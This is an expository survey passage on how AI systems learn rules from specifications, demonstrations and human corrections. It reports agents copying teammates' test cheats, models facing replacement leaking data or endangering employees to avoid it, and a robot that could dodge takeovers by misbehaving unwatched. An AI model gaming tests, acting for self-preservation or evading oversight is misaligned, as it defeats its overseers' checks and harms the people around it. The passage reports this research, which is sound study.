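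How a cheat looked greatly affected how often it was copied. That teammate cheated with a configuration file that looks like an ordinary part of a test setup. Another teammate's code ended the test early with a bare exit command, which looks out of place, and Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in only 19 per cent of submissions. Hu and colleagues add that some weaker models may have failed to copy a cheat because they couldn't make it work.

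### Reading the rules before the examples

Every agent in Vaid's experiments had a written rule against cheating in its instructions. Developers can also put rules into the training. Some write a long document describing how a model should behave, often called a model specification or constitution, and fine-tune the model on example answers that follow it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a step between the model's general training on text and this fine-tuning. They trained the model on many machine-written documents discussing the specification and the reasons for it.

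The simplest test used answers that stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The answers don't give a reason for the preference, and someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap, because it is American or just because they like it. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another trained on documents that explained them by support for America. Both then trained on identical cheese answers. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

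Li and colleagues also tried the method on harmful actions by agents. In their test, a model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It then has a chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The training examples were short conversations in which no such opportunity arose. Their comparison method used the same kind of examples with written reasoning about the specification, but no documents beforehand. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions:

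| Training | Qwen2.5-32B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor example answers | 68 | 54 |
| Example answers with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then example answers | 5 | 7 |

The documents' advantage can disappear as the number of examples grows. Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 examples, and with the largest amounts, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show which method was better. With smaller amounts, a model with the documents needed only a tenth to a sixtieth as many examples to do as well as one without them, though the documents themselves came to 41 million tokens.

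Li and colleagues then used the method to compare three specifications containing the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one added many detailed subrules, and one added explanations of the values behind each rule, equal in length to the subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. They also counted how often a model twisted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 20 per cent with the rules alone, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

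Explanations might help because a model can apply a reason to a case the rules don't mention. The cup robot's owner could list every rug in the house, but explaining that the rugs stain easily would also cover a new rug or a pale sofa. However, the comparison included only one specification and one kind of harmful action, and subrules worked too.

### How far the documents carry

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment with six models and got weaker results. They measured whether documents and cheese answers together had more effect than the two had separately. If T is how strongly a model expresses a value, the measure is

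T(both) − T(answers only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

This is above zero if the documents change what the model learns from the cheese answers, and zero if they simply make the model more pro-American, whatever it reads about cheese afterwards. Of the twelve results (six models, two values each), six were clearly positive, one was borderline and five showed no clear effect. Even Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the original experiment, showed the effect for America but not for affordability.

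The result on harmful actions held up better. When Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B themselves, the rate of harmful actions was 6 per cent with the documents and 44 per cent with the example answers alone. When they replaced 2 per cent of the examples with answers that violated the specification, the rate rose to 31 per cent with the documents and 65 per cent without them. At 20 per cent, the model trained on the documents was as harmful as one with neither kind of training. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and reached that point only when 80 per cent of the examples violated the specification.

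They found an even sharper reversal in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter ranks the crews by qualifications and by how long they have waited for work, without mentioning cost. They trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the assignments with ones that broke the charter to save money reduced this to 13 per cent. In conversation, both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally, so asking a model about its rules would not reveal the change.

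These experiments involve examples that contradict the rules, but Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the examples merely leave out, which is closer to the rug problem. They trained models on assignments that followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five fully. On the other two, which appeared only in the documents, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a version not given the documents. For Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The benefit shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples.

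In a second test, models read about an imaginary programming language and then trained on programs that used four of its unusual rules but not four others. After this training, the models followed the four unused rules less often than before. Baines and colleagues found this surprising, but imitation is a plausible explanation. A program that never uses a feature looks the same whether the programmer didn't need it or the language doesn't have it, and learning to copy such programs makes a model less likely to use the feature in either case.

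Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. In a test where another Google model answered without written reasoning, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

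Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in deliberately simple settings, and AI companies may have better methods than those they have published. Given the study's results, it is still risky to rely on documents to teach a model a rule that no example shows.

### Conflicts within a written specification

Written rules can also contradict each other or leave a case undecided. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases by making models choose between values. They paired values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models express in use, and had language models write more than 300,000 requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

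Twelve leading models answered each request, and an AI judge scored every answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values had the larger one. They counted 1.5 or above as high. For example, if six models scored 6 and six scored 3, the standard deviation would be exactly 1.5. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

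They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification at the time. All five failed in 0.7 per cent of cases where the models disagreed little, and in 9.7 per cent of cases where they disagreed strongly. The failure of five varied answers suggests that in some cases no answer could have satisfied the whole specification. For example, a principle of assuming good intentions can conflict with safety restrictions when someone asks for risky information that also has legitimate research uses.

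The link between disagreement and failure does not prove that the specification caused either. Models may disagree about some requests and answer them badly because those requests are harder. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of training also affect the answers, and that relying on Claude models for values and judgements may have biased the results.

The checks showed how much the specification's wording leaves open to interpretation. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied with the specification, and any two of them agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. In one case, a user asked the model to rework some text, and it also raised objections. One judge approved because the specification lets a model push back as a conscientious employee would, while another disapproved because the user had asked only for a rewrite.

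The share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models failed was 9.7 per cent when a failure required objections from a majority of judges, and 49.4 per cent when one objection was enough. Developers often use language models as judges to select example answers for training. With a specification this open to interpretation, the choice of judge would partly determine which answers the next model learns to imitate.

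## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

To infer rules that nobody thought to write down, a program can examine demonstrations and identify better options that the demonstrator passed up. Chou, Berenson and Ozay's 2018 method used only logic, so it could leave several possible maps of the forbidden area with no way to tell which was most likely. Later methods rank the possible rules by probability, and researchers call the field inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

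### Finding the most likely rule

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows the reward and how the world responds to each action. They also assume that people usually choose well, though not perfectly. The probability of a whole run ξ then rises exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

P(ξ) = e^{R(ξ)} / Z.

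Z is the sum of e^{R(ξ)} over every possible run, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A rule C removes some runs, so Z shrinks to Z(C), the sum over the runs that remain. The probability of N independent demonstrations is the product of their e^{R(ξ)} terms divided by Z(C)^N, or zero if any of them breaks the rule. The rule does not affect the numerator, so the most likely rule is the one that makes Z(C) smallest without excluding a demonstration. This rule forbids as much as possible of the behaviour that was probable under the reward but never appeared in the demonstrations.

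Suppose the cup robot can reach the table by three separate routes, worth −2, −3 and −4, and the person takes the second in all five demonstrations. With no rule, a person would take the first route with probability 0.67, the second with 0.24 and the third with 0.09. The possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Chance of each demonstration | Chance of all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.0009 |
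| First route forbidden | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Third route forbidden | 0.27 | 0.0014 |
| Both forbidden | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the first route explains much of what the demonstrators did, because it is the best route and nobody took it, while forbidding the third explains little, because few people would have taken it anyway. But forbidding both gets the highest score. This is overfitting, and it happens with any set of demonstrations if the program may choose any rule, because the program will then forbid everything it has not seen.

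The third route also shows how this method differs from Chou and colleagues'. They assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator who would never take a worse route, so they could infer nothing from its absence. This method assumes that people sometimes choose badly, so if a worse route never appears in the demonstrations, that is weak evidence that it is forbidden.

Bayes' rule shows how weak the evidence about the third route is. If the four possibilities in the table start out equally likely, the five demonstrations make it 99.8 per cent probable that the first route is forbidden and 83 per cent probable that the third is. If the designer starts with a 10 per cent chance that the third route is forbidden, the demonstrations raise that to about 35 per cent. The starting assumptions hardly affect the conclusion about the first route but largely determine the conclusion about the third.

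### Adding one rule at a time

Scobee and Sastry suggest several ways to avoid forbidding everything. The designer can supply a list of plausible rules or penalise long lists of prohibitions. Scobee and Sastry chose instead to add small rules one at a time and stop early. Each rule forbids a single state, action or feature (such as a type of floor).

In each round, the program calculates how likely a person following the current rules would be to enter each state, take each action or meet each feature at least once in a run. It then forbids the most likely one that appears in no demonstration. This greedy procedure may miss the best combination of rules, but after i rounds its rules remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i such rules could have removed. This minimum share is 75 per cent for two rules and never falls below about 63 per cent.

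The program stops adding rules when a new one would barely reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the predicted behaviour. In the example with three routes, the divergence is 1.41 with no rule, 0.31 with the first route forbidden, and zero with the third forbidden as well. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, which would lead the program to forbid the third route too. If the third route were worth −6, forbidding it would reduce the divergence by only 0.05, so the program would still allow it.

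The divergence depends on the proportions of the demonstrations, not their number. Scobee and Sastry chose it because the raw probability of a set of demonstrations shrinks as the set grows. But this means that five identical demonstrations lead to the same rules as five hundred. If only the first route were forbidden, there would still be a 21 per cent chance that five people all took the second, so five demonstrations are weak evidence that the third is also forbidden, while five hundred would be overwhelming evidence.

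Their first test used a 9-by-9 grid, where a simulated traveller takes short paths from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. Given 100 demonstrations, the program correctly identified forbidden cells, actions and features, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. A traveller heading for the bottom right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban. Missing the ban does no harm on this task but could on one with a goal in the top left.

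The program inferred more false rules when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it could match the data closely while getting many of the rules wrong, so a close match is poor evidence that the rules are right.

In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle, and the researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square. The program correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's cells, but the cells it did mark made the missed ones unlikely to be visited. It also wrongly marked three cells of open floor as forbidden. With a lower threshold, the program would have found more of the obstacle but risked inferring more false rules.

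### Continuous movement and varied tasks

Checking rules one by one requires a short list of states and an exact description of how actions change them, and neither is available for a walking robot. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a neural network, ζ(s, a), whose output is near 1 if action a looks allowed in state s and near 0 if it looks forbidden. Later papers call this method ICRL.

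The program alternates between training a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint and adjusting the network to raise ζ on the expert's steps and lower it on the policy's. Where the expert and the policy behave alike, these adjustments cancel out. A further term pushes ζ towards 1 everywhere, so that the network forbids no more than necessary. The procedure resembles adversarial imitation, except that the designer supplies the task reward and the network learns only the prohibitions.

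One of their tests was a small version of the boat race. The agent is meant to drive clockwise round a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it moves on to a gold tile. An agent that only maximises points moves back and forth on to one gold tile and scores more than the expert. With the constraint learned from the expert's laps, the agent matched the expert. The method also worked on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which could move backwards more easily than forwards but were not allowed past a certain point behind them.

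A version of Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation, adapted to use the known reward, did as well as ICRL on all three tasks. The methods differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraint learned on Ant to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a different robot with a different reward. With ICRL's constraint, both robots reached the expert's level. With the constraint from adversarial imitation, they broke no rules but earned less than robots given no constraint, probably because it forbade too much. For the different robot, the researchers had first retrained the constraint on position alone, which gave the network a valuable hint about what the rule concerned.

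Varied tasks also help to prevent false rules, as Kim and colleagues' work on shared constraints showed. Yang and Sibai (2025) build on that method in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, and highlight Qadri and colleagues' proof that even an ideal version of it recovers a larger set than the forbidden states. The set also includes every state from which the robot can no longer avoid a forbidden one. A robot travelling at full speed ten centimetres from the staircase is still on permitted floor, but no competent demonstrator would be in that state.

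The larger set is more useful for the robot in the demonstrations, since that robot needs to slow down before it reaches the stairs. But the set depends on the robot's brakes. A robot that stops more slowly could obey the learned rule and still fall, while one that stops faster would keep further away than necessary.

### Demonstrators with different or unknown aims

People who obey the same rules may want different things. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated one traveller who liked grass and another who liked rocks, neither of whom could enter water. Their program isn't told which traveller produced each demonstration. It repeatedly sorts the demonstrations into groups, estimates what each group wants, and marks unvisited cells as forbidden if that makes the full set of demonstrations more probable.

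The program marked the water as forbidden, but also some ordinary cells that neither traveller had any reason to visit. On a grid of 25 cells, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for ICRL. If every cell is marked as either allowed or forbidden, an error of 0.027 corresponds to less than one wrong cell, and 0.25 to about six.

Allowing for different preferences explains little of that improvement. In a separate comparison over 50 sets of demonstrations, the error was 0.023 when the program assumed two kinds of traveller and 0.027 when it assumed one, a difference well within the spread of the results. Both versions estimated the travellers' preferences from the data, while the earlier maximum-likelihood method treated them as known. Estimating the preferences may have mattered more than the number of kinds of traveller.

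Estimating preferences and prohibitions together is risky because many combinations of the two can explain the same demonstrations. Liu and colleagues say this is why most methods assume that the designer knows the reward. Lindner and colleagues' method avoids the problem by inferring neither and confining the robot to mixtures of the demonstrated runs. This is safe for any rule that limits average cost, because a mixture's average cost is the average of its parts' costs, so choosing at random among safe behaviours can't take the robot over the limit.

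Other methods estimate the uncertainty in the constraints they infer. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes several. VICRL estimates a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single one. Another lets the designer choose a confidence level, such as 95 per cent, and looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. When demonstrations are scarce, a high confidence level would generally require a stricter constraint.

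### Demonstrators who sometimes break the rule

In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single violation removes a rule from consideration. If the person drives over the rug in one recording out of fifty, the program can never infer a rule against it, however strong the evidence from the other 49 is.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, treat each rule as a penalty. They start from the known reward and estimate what has to be subtracted from it to explain how people behave. Suppose the route across the rug is four metres long and the detour is five, each metre loses one point, and the person crosses once in fifty deliveries. If p is the penalty for crossing, the exponential formula gives

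1/49 = e^{−4 − p} / e^{−5} = e^{1 − p},

so p is about 4.9 points. On simulated grids, Glazier and colleagues' method also recovered absolute prohibitions about as well as Scobee and Sastry's did, and it worked when actions sometimes failed at random.

They use a penalty because people break some rules for good reasons, such as speeding in an emergency. But a large enough bonus outweighs any penalty, and here 3.9 points for quick delivery would be enough. The estimate also doesn't show whether the one crossing was a justified exception or a lapse.

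### Rules about the order of events

Some rules concern the order of events. Suppose the robot may cross the rug, but only after wiping its wheels on a mat. Being on the rug is sometimes allowed and sometimes forbidden, so no list of forbidden states can express the rule. Temporal logic can express it with the operator "until", as in "the robot stays off the rug until it has wiped its wheels".

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2018) presents a way to learn such rules. According to Scobee and Sastry, the method calculates the probability that a demonstrator is trying to satisfy a given true-or-false specification. A specification can require one thing to happen before another, and the designer can join specifications with "and", for example to require both avoiding obstacles and reaching the goal.

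By the earlier derivation, if ordinary behaviour would satisfy a rule of this kind in a fraction q of runs, imposing the rule makes each demonstration that obeys it 1/q times as probable. Twenty such demonstrations favour the rule over no rule by a factor of about a million if half of ordinary runs would satisfy it, but only about eight if 90 per cent would.

Stricter rules have an advantage here too. If nobody touches the rug in any demonstration, a total ban explains the recordings at least as well as the rule about wiping. A single recording in which the person wipes the wheels and then crosses rules out the ban but is consistent with the rule about wiping.

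The number of possible rules also makes inference harder. Twenty events, such as picking up the cup or opening a door, form 190 pairs. If the order within each pair were random, with either order equally likely, about 12 pairs would come in the same order in all five of a person's demonstrations by chance, and each would look like a rule. Twenty demonstrations would almost eliminate these accidents, but a habit, such as always turning on the light before picking up the cup, would still look like a rule.

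### Results on benchmarks

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested several methods on four simulated tasks. In Goal, a robot has to reach targets while avoiding obstacles, and in Circle it has to stay inside a boundary. Button and Push involve handling objects among hazards. People recorded 40 demonstrations of each task from a keyboard without breaking any rule. The table gives the average safety cost per episode (lower is better), followed by the reward:

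| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 57.2 / 26.7 | 250.4 / 43.2 | 431.8 / 11.7 | 238.6 / 0.7 |
| ICRL | 42.8 / −0.5 | 34.1 / 8.2 | 145.9 / −15.8 | 178.8 / 1.2 |
| VICRL | 63.0 / 21.9 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 55.8 / −9.1 |
| Adversarial imitation | 44.8 / 7.2 | 34.0 / 11.9 | 98.2 / 0.1 | 88.0 / 0.8 |
| People | 0 / 11.4 | 0 / 24.3 | 0 / 14.1 | 0 / 7.5 |

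For the first two rows, the researchers tried two training settings, and the table shows the one with the lower cost.

On Circle, where the rule is a simple boundary, VICRL removed nearly all the violations and earned slightly more reward than people did. On Goal, it was no safer than training on the reward alone. On Button and Push, it was much safer, but largely because the robot stopped attempting the task.

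Adversarial imitation infers no constraint and ignores the task reward, yet it matched or beat ICRL on most measures. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods used different underlying training algorithms. Results also varied widely between training runs, and each method had only three. On Goal, for example, ICRL's cost of 42.8 has a standard deviation of 35.4.

Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method lowers the estimated value of states unlike those in the demonstrations, and it doesn't infer a constraint either. It was safer than adversarial imitation on every task, with costs of 34.2, 29.3, 70.1 and 57.2, but it earned negative rewards on Button and Push. The people committed no violations on Goal, Button or Push, and no method came close to that.

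In *Simplifying constraint inference with inverse reinforcement learning* (2024), Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth had already found that plain inverse reinforcement learning can do as well as special methods for inferring constraints. This makes sense because, on a single task, a constraint is equivalent to a penalty λc of the right size, so a program can learn that penalty without separating the rule c from its weight λ.

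The separation is useful when the reward changes, because λ can then change too. This advantage does not appear in tests that keep the original reward.

### Inventing the alternatives that nobody tried

ICRL has to run policies that may break a rule before it can learn the rule. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot would have to fall down the staircase to learn to avoid it. ICSDICE needs no new trials, but it relies on recorded behaviour, which may already include violations.

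In October 2026, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, proposed a method that learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. They call it CF-KKT, where CF stands for counterfactual. It works in four steps:

1. A network learns from the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
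2. The program takes stretches of 24 steps from the demonstrations, adds random changes to the actions, and uses the network to predict where the altered actions would lead.
3. It compares each altered stretch with the original, counting the reward over the 24 steps and an estimate of the reward still to come. It keeps those that score higher.
4. A second network learns to mark the kept stretches as forbidden and the demonstrations as allowed.

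This applies Chou and colleagues' earlier argument to imagined routes. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is perfect and the predictions and reward estimates are exact, every stretch the program keeps breaks the constraint somewhere.

The proof does not identify where in a stretch the rule is broken, so the program trains on the average over the whole stretch, which can also mark permitted states as forbidden. In tests on five simulated robots, between 92 and 100 per cent of the kept stretches broke the rule at some point, and between 75 and 100 per cent of the states in them were forbidden. When the rule limited how far back the HalfCheetah robot could go, none of the kept stretches broke it on the first step, but 83 per cent were breaking it by the last.

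The other half of the name comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which any optimal solution to a well-behaved constrained problem must meet. Let c be a function that is positive where the rule forbids something and zero or less elsewhere. Leaving aside the terms that describe how the robot moves, the conditions are

∇r = λ∇c, with λ ≥ 0, c ≤ 0 and λc = 0,

where ∇ is the direction and rate of steepest increase. Away from the limit, λ is zero, so no small change can improve the reward. At the limit, small changes could still improve it, but they would break the rule. If a person steers along an invisible line, and the reward would rise on the far side of it, the line is probably a boundary. Zhang and colleagues apply an approximate version of these conditions to one step at a time, because applying them to whole runs made training fail.

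The method needs both the imagined alternatives and the optimality conditions. With only the imagined alternatives, the network classified every recorded transition in the test data as forbidden, and some robots hardly moved. The network allowed too much on four of the five tasks when only the optimality conditions were used.

### How well the alternatives work

Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas in four simulated mazes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. Under every method, they marked the 15 per cent of positions with the highest scores as forbidden. The result therefore shows that CF-KKT ranks positions better, but it is weaker evidence about whether CF-KKT sets the right cutoff between allowed and forbidden positions.

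They then trained five simulated robots to obey the learned constraints. The table gives the average number of steps in 1,000 on which each robot broke the true rule:

| Robot and rule | ICSDICE | CF-KKT, true reward | CF-KKT, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
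| HalfCheetah, limit on position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the true reward, CF-KKT reduced violations on all five tasks, by between 35 and 97 per cent. The robots still learned their final policies from a dataset that included unsafe behaviour, after the transitions that CF-KKT judged unsafe were removed. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn a constraint without unsafe data, but not that a robot can learn the whole task without it.

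When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict it, violations rose on every task and exceeded ICSDICE's on two. The optimality conditions depend on the reward's slope, which a network can get wrong even when it predicts the amount of reward accurately. Training the network to also match the true slope reduced violations on all five tasks, for example to 51.1 on HalfCheetah. But a designer who knows the true reward's slope in every state already knows nearly everything about the reward.

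The method is also sensitive to errors in the predicted motion. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on this effect only for a simpler version, in which the designer knows the form of the rule and the program has to find one number. When the prediction network's errors are small, the estimate shifts at most roughly in proportion to them, though the multiplier can be large if the demonstrations barely determine the answer. With one demonstration each, this version estimated the limit as −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for Ant, when the true value for both was −3. The Ant estimate would forbid almost a whole unit of permitted ground. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that fitted the optimality conditions poorly.

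The full method has no such limit. Its prediction network learns only from the demonstrations, yet has to predict what happens when the robot departs from them. If it underestimates how much a permitted carpet slows the wheels, the route across the carpet looks better than the person's route, and the program forbids it. If it wrongly predicts that the wheels would stick on the forbidden rug, crossing the rug looks like a poor choice, and the program learns nothing about the rule. Doubling the imagined stretches to 48 steps increased violations on all five tasks, perhaps because prediction errors accumulate.

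### When the demonstrator wanted something else

These methods infer a rule from the difference between what people did and what would have earned the most reward. Anything else that causes such a difference can be mistaken for a rule.

Suppose that nothing is forbidden in the example with three routes. If the designer's reward is right and people choose as the formula assumes, all five demonstrations will avoid the first route only 0.4 per cent of the time. But if the demonstrator dislikes the noise on that route, so that it is worth −5 to them instead of −2, all five will avoid it 62 per cent of the time, and each time the program wrongly infers that the route is forbidden. Carelessness can cause the same mistake, since someone who picks routes at random will avoid the first one in all five demonstrations 13 per cent of the time.

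More demonstrations correct both errors, because the person eventually takes the first route and so shows that it is allowed. More demonstrations don't help if the person never takes that route, either because they strongly dislike it or because they don't know it exists.

Yang and Sibai describe the same problem in their method, which compares the expert with a controller that ignores safety. If the expert acts differently from that controller for any reason other than safety, the method treats the states the expert avoided as forbidden, so the learned rule is too strict.

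An overly strict rule can make a robot less safe, because a designer who sees it refusing permitted routes will probably loosen the threshold, and the program may then drop real rules along with the false ones. The program can also miss a rule when the designer's reward undervalues a forbidden shortcut, because the reward already explains why the shortcut is absent from the demonstrations.

A designer can reduce both errors by learning the reward where the rule does not apply. Scobee and Sastry first recorded their volunteers crossing the same floor without the obstacle and estimated the reward from those walks, so any general preference for certain paths was already part of the reward when they added the obstacle. The cup robot's owner could do the same by recording some deliveries with the rug rolled up. This works for a rug, but a designer can rarely record how people would drive without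 traffic laws.

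## Corrections, failures and other evidence beyond demonstrations

A demonstration records what people do when they are in control. But a person can also watch the robot drive and respond to its mistakes, including ones that no competent demonstrator would make.

### Labels on the robot's own states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the expert's advice in the states where the learner needs it. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011 as a loop:

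1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

At the end, the designer keeps whichever policy did best in validation. Under some conditions on the loss, and after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger finds a policy for which

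J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant.

As before, T is the number of steps and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. ε_N is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve over the states collected in all N rounds. For 200 steps and an error rate of 0.001, cloning's bound on the extra cost was 40. If ε_N is also 0.001 and u is 3, DAgger's bound is 0.6 plus the constant. If the cup robot strays onto the edge of the rug, an expert can back it off in a few steps, so u is small. At the top of the staircase, one wrong action can ruin every remaining step, so u is about as large as T and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

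Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, adding one lap of about 1,000 labelled images in each round. The cloned policy kept falling off however many of the expert's laps it trained on, because the laps were nearly all alike. The DAgger policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so its recordings never showed Mario right next to an obstacle. The DAgger policy got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those positions and the policy learned to get out.

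DAgger can fill the gap at the right end of the counter. When the robot sets off towards the rug, the person labels that state with a left turn, and the next policy learns the detour. But if every practice run starts at the left end, the robot never reaches a state where the person would tell it to do anything but head straight for the table. The label also doesn't include the reason for the turn. And because the robot has to make its mistakes before anyone can label them, the method is tolerable when a mistake means crossing a rug, but not when it means falling down a staircase.

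### Taking over the controls

People are also poor at labelling actions while the learner is driving. They steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, and in DAgger their steering may have no effect. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the expert takes over when the learner enters a state the expert considers unsafe, and keeps control until the vehicle is safe again. The method adds only these recoveries to the training data.

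Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. Each policy started from 10,000 of the expert's actions and then trained on more. In the tests, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle. The DAgger policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and the policy trained on takeovers did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little driving data for firm statistical conclusions. They also say training on takeovers is unsuitable where a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

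The takeovers also helped show where the policy was unreliable. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and measured how much the networks disagreed whenever the expert took over. They averaged this disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers and used the result as a threshold. In simulation, runs that began above the threshold had 12 times the collision rate of those that began below it. For the cup robot, such a measure would probably flag the floor behind the sofa, where there is no data, but it might miss the rug if all the networks had learned to head straight for the table.

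Takeovers can require much less work than new demonstrations. *AutoIntervene* (2026) reports that two rounds of takeovers raised average success by 49.1 percentage points across seven robot tasks. They took about 74 per cent less additional recording time than full demonstrations and improved success more. Its program decides when to return control to the robot, because people tend to keep control in states the robot can already handle.

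### When people step in

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) can learn from a handful of takeovers because it also uses the moments when the person doesn't intervene, which suggest that the robot is doing well enough. This makes better use of the person's time, but if the owner is looking at a phone while the robot crosses the rug, the program may count the lack of intervention as approval.

Even attentive people may not intervene at the right moment. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, in 24 runs totaling about 200,000 steps. On average, the robot's latest action was about as good when people took over as when they didn't. People took over after the robot had gone a while without making progress. Supervisors who respond to stalled progress might not stop a robot from cutting across a rug, because it is still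 moving toward its goal. These tasks had no forbidden areas, and people told to protect a rug might watch for different things, but the result is a reason not to assume an action is allowed because nobody took over.

The corrections were also worse than ordinary demonstrations, and people sometimes used a different strategy from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints about what to try. Their program gives the robot a small bonus for the steps a person controls, and the robot still learns from the task reward.

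A bonus like this would teach the robot to make the mistakes that bring a person to help, because reinforcement learning normally passes the value of a reward back to the steps that led to it. To prevent this, the program keeps two estimates of value. One includes the bonus for the current step, and the other leaves the bonus out and supplies the value of everything afterwards. Success was stable over a fifty-fold range of bonuses with this separation, but without it, success fell as the bonus grew.

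On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, the method achieved 10 to 50 per cent higher success than the alternatives, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. It was also tested on two harder tasks with two arms, against reinforcement learning that also imitated the corrections. It put a bottle into a bag's side pocket in 50 per cent of 30 attempts, while the other method never did. It poured out a test tube of coffee beans in 70 per cent of ten attempts, compared with 30 per cent for the other method.

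Another method, RLIF, penalises the states just before a takeover, which is closer to what the rug's owner wants. But a takeover doesn't identify the rule. If the owner grabs the controls as the robot, carrying a full cup, speeds across the rug towards the cat, the reason could be the rug, the speed, the cup or the cat. A robot that learns only to avoid takeovers could also do so by crossing the rug when nobody is watching.

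Showing people what a robot has learned can make their corrections more relevant. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which people taught a robot to assemble a chair. When the robot showed what it had learned, on a screen or through augmented reality and touch, in every trial people corrected the part of the task it was performing. The cup robot could show its planned route before leaving the counter, so the owner could object before it reached the rug.

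### Runs marked as failures

A run that someone has marked as a failure is direct negative evidence, which ordinary demonstrations lack. In 2016 Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended inverse reinforcement learning to use it. Their program matches the average features of the successful runs and moves away from those of the failures. Leaving aside the weight it learns from the successes, the failures give feature k a weight in the reward of

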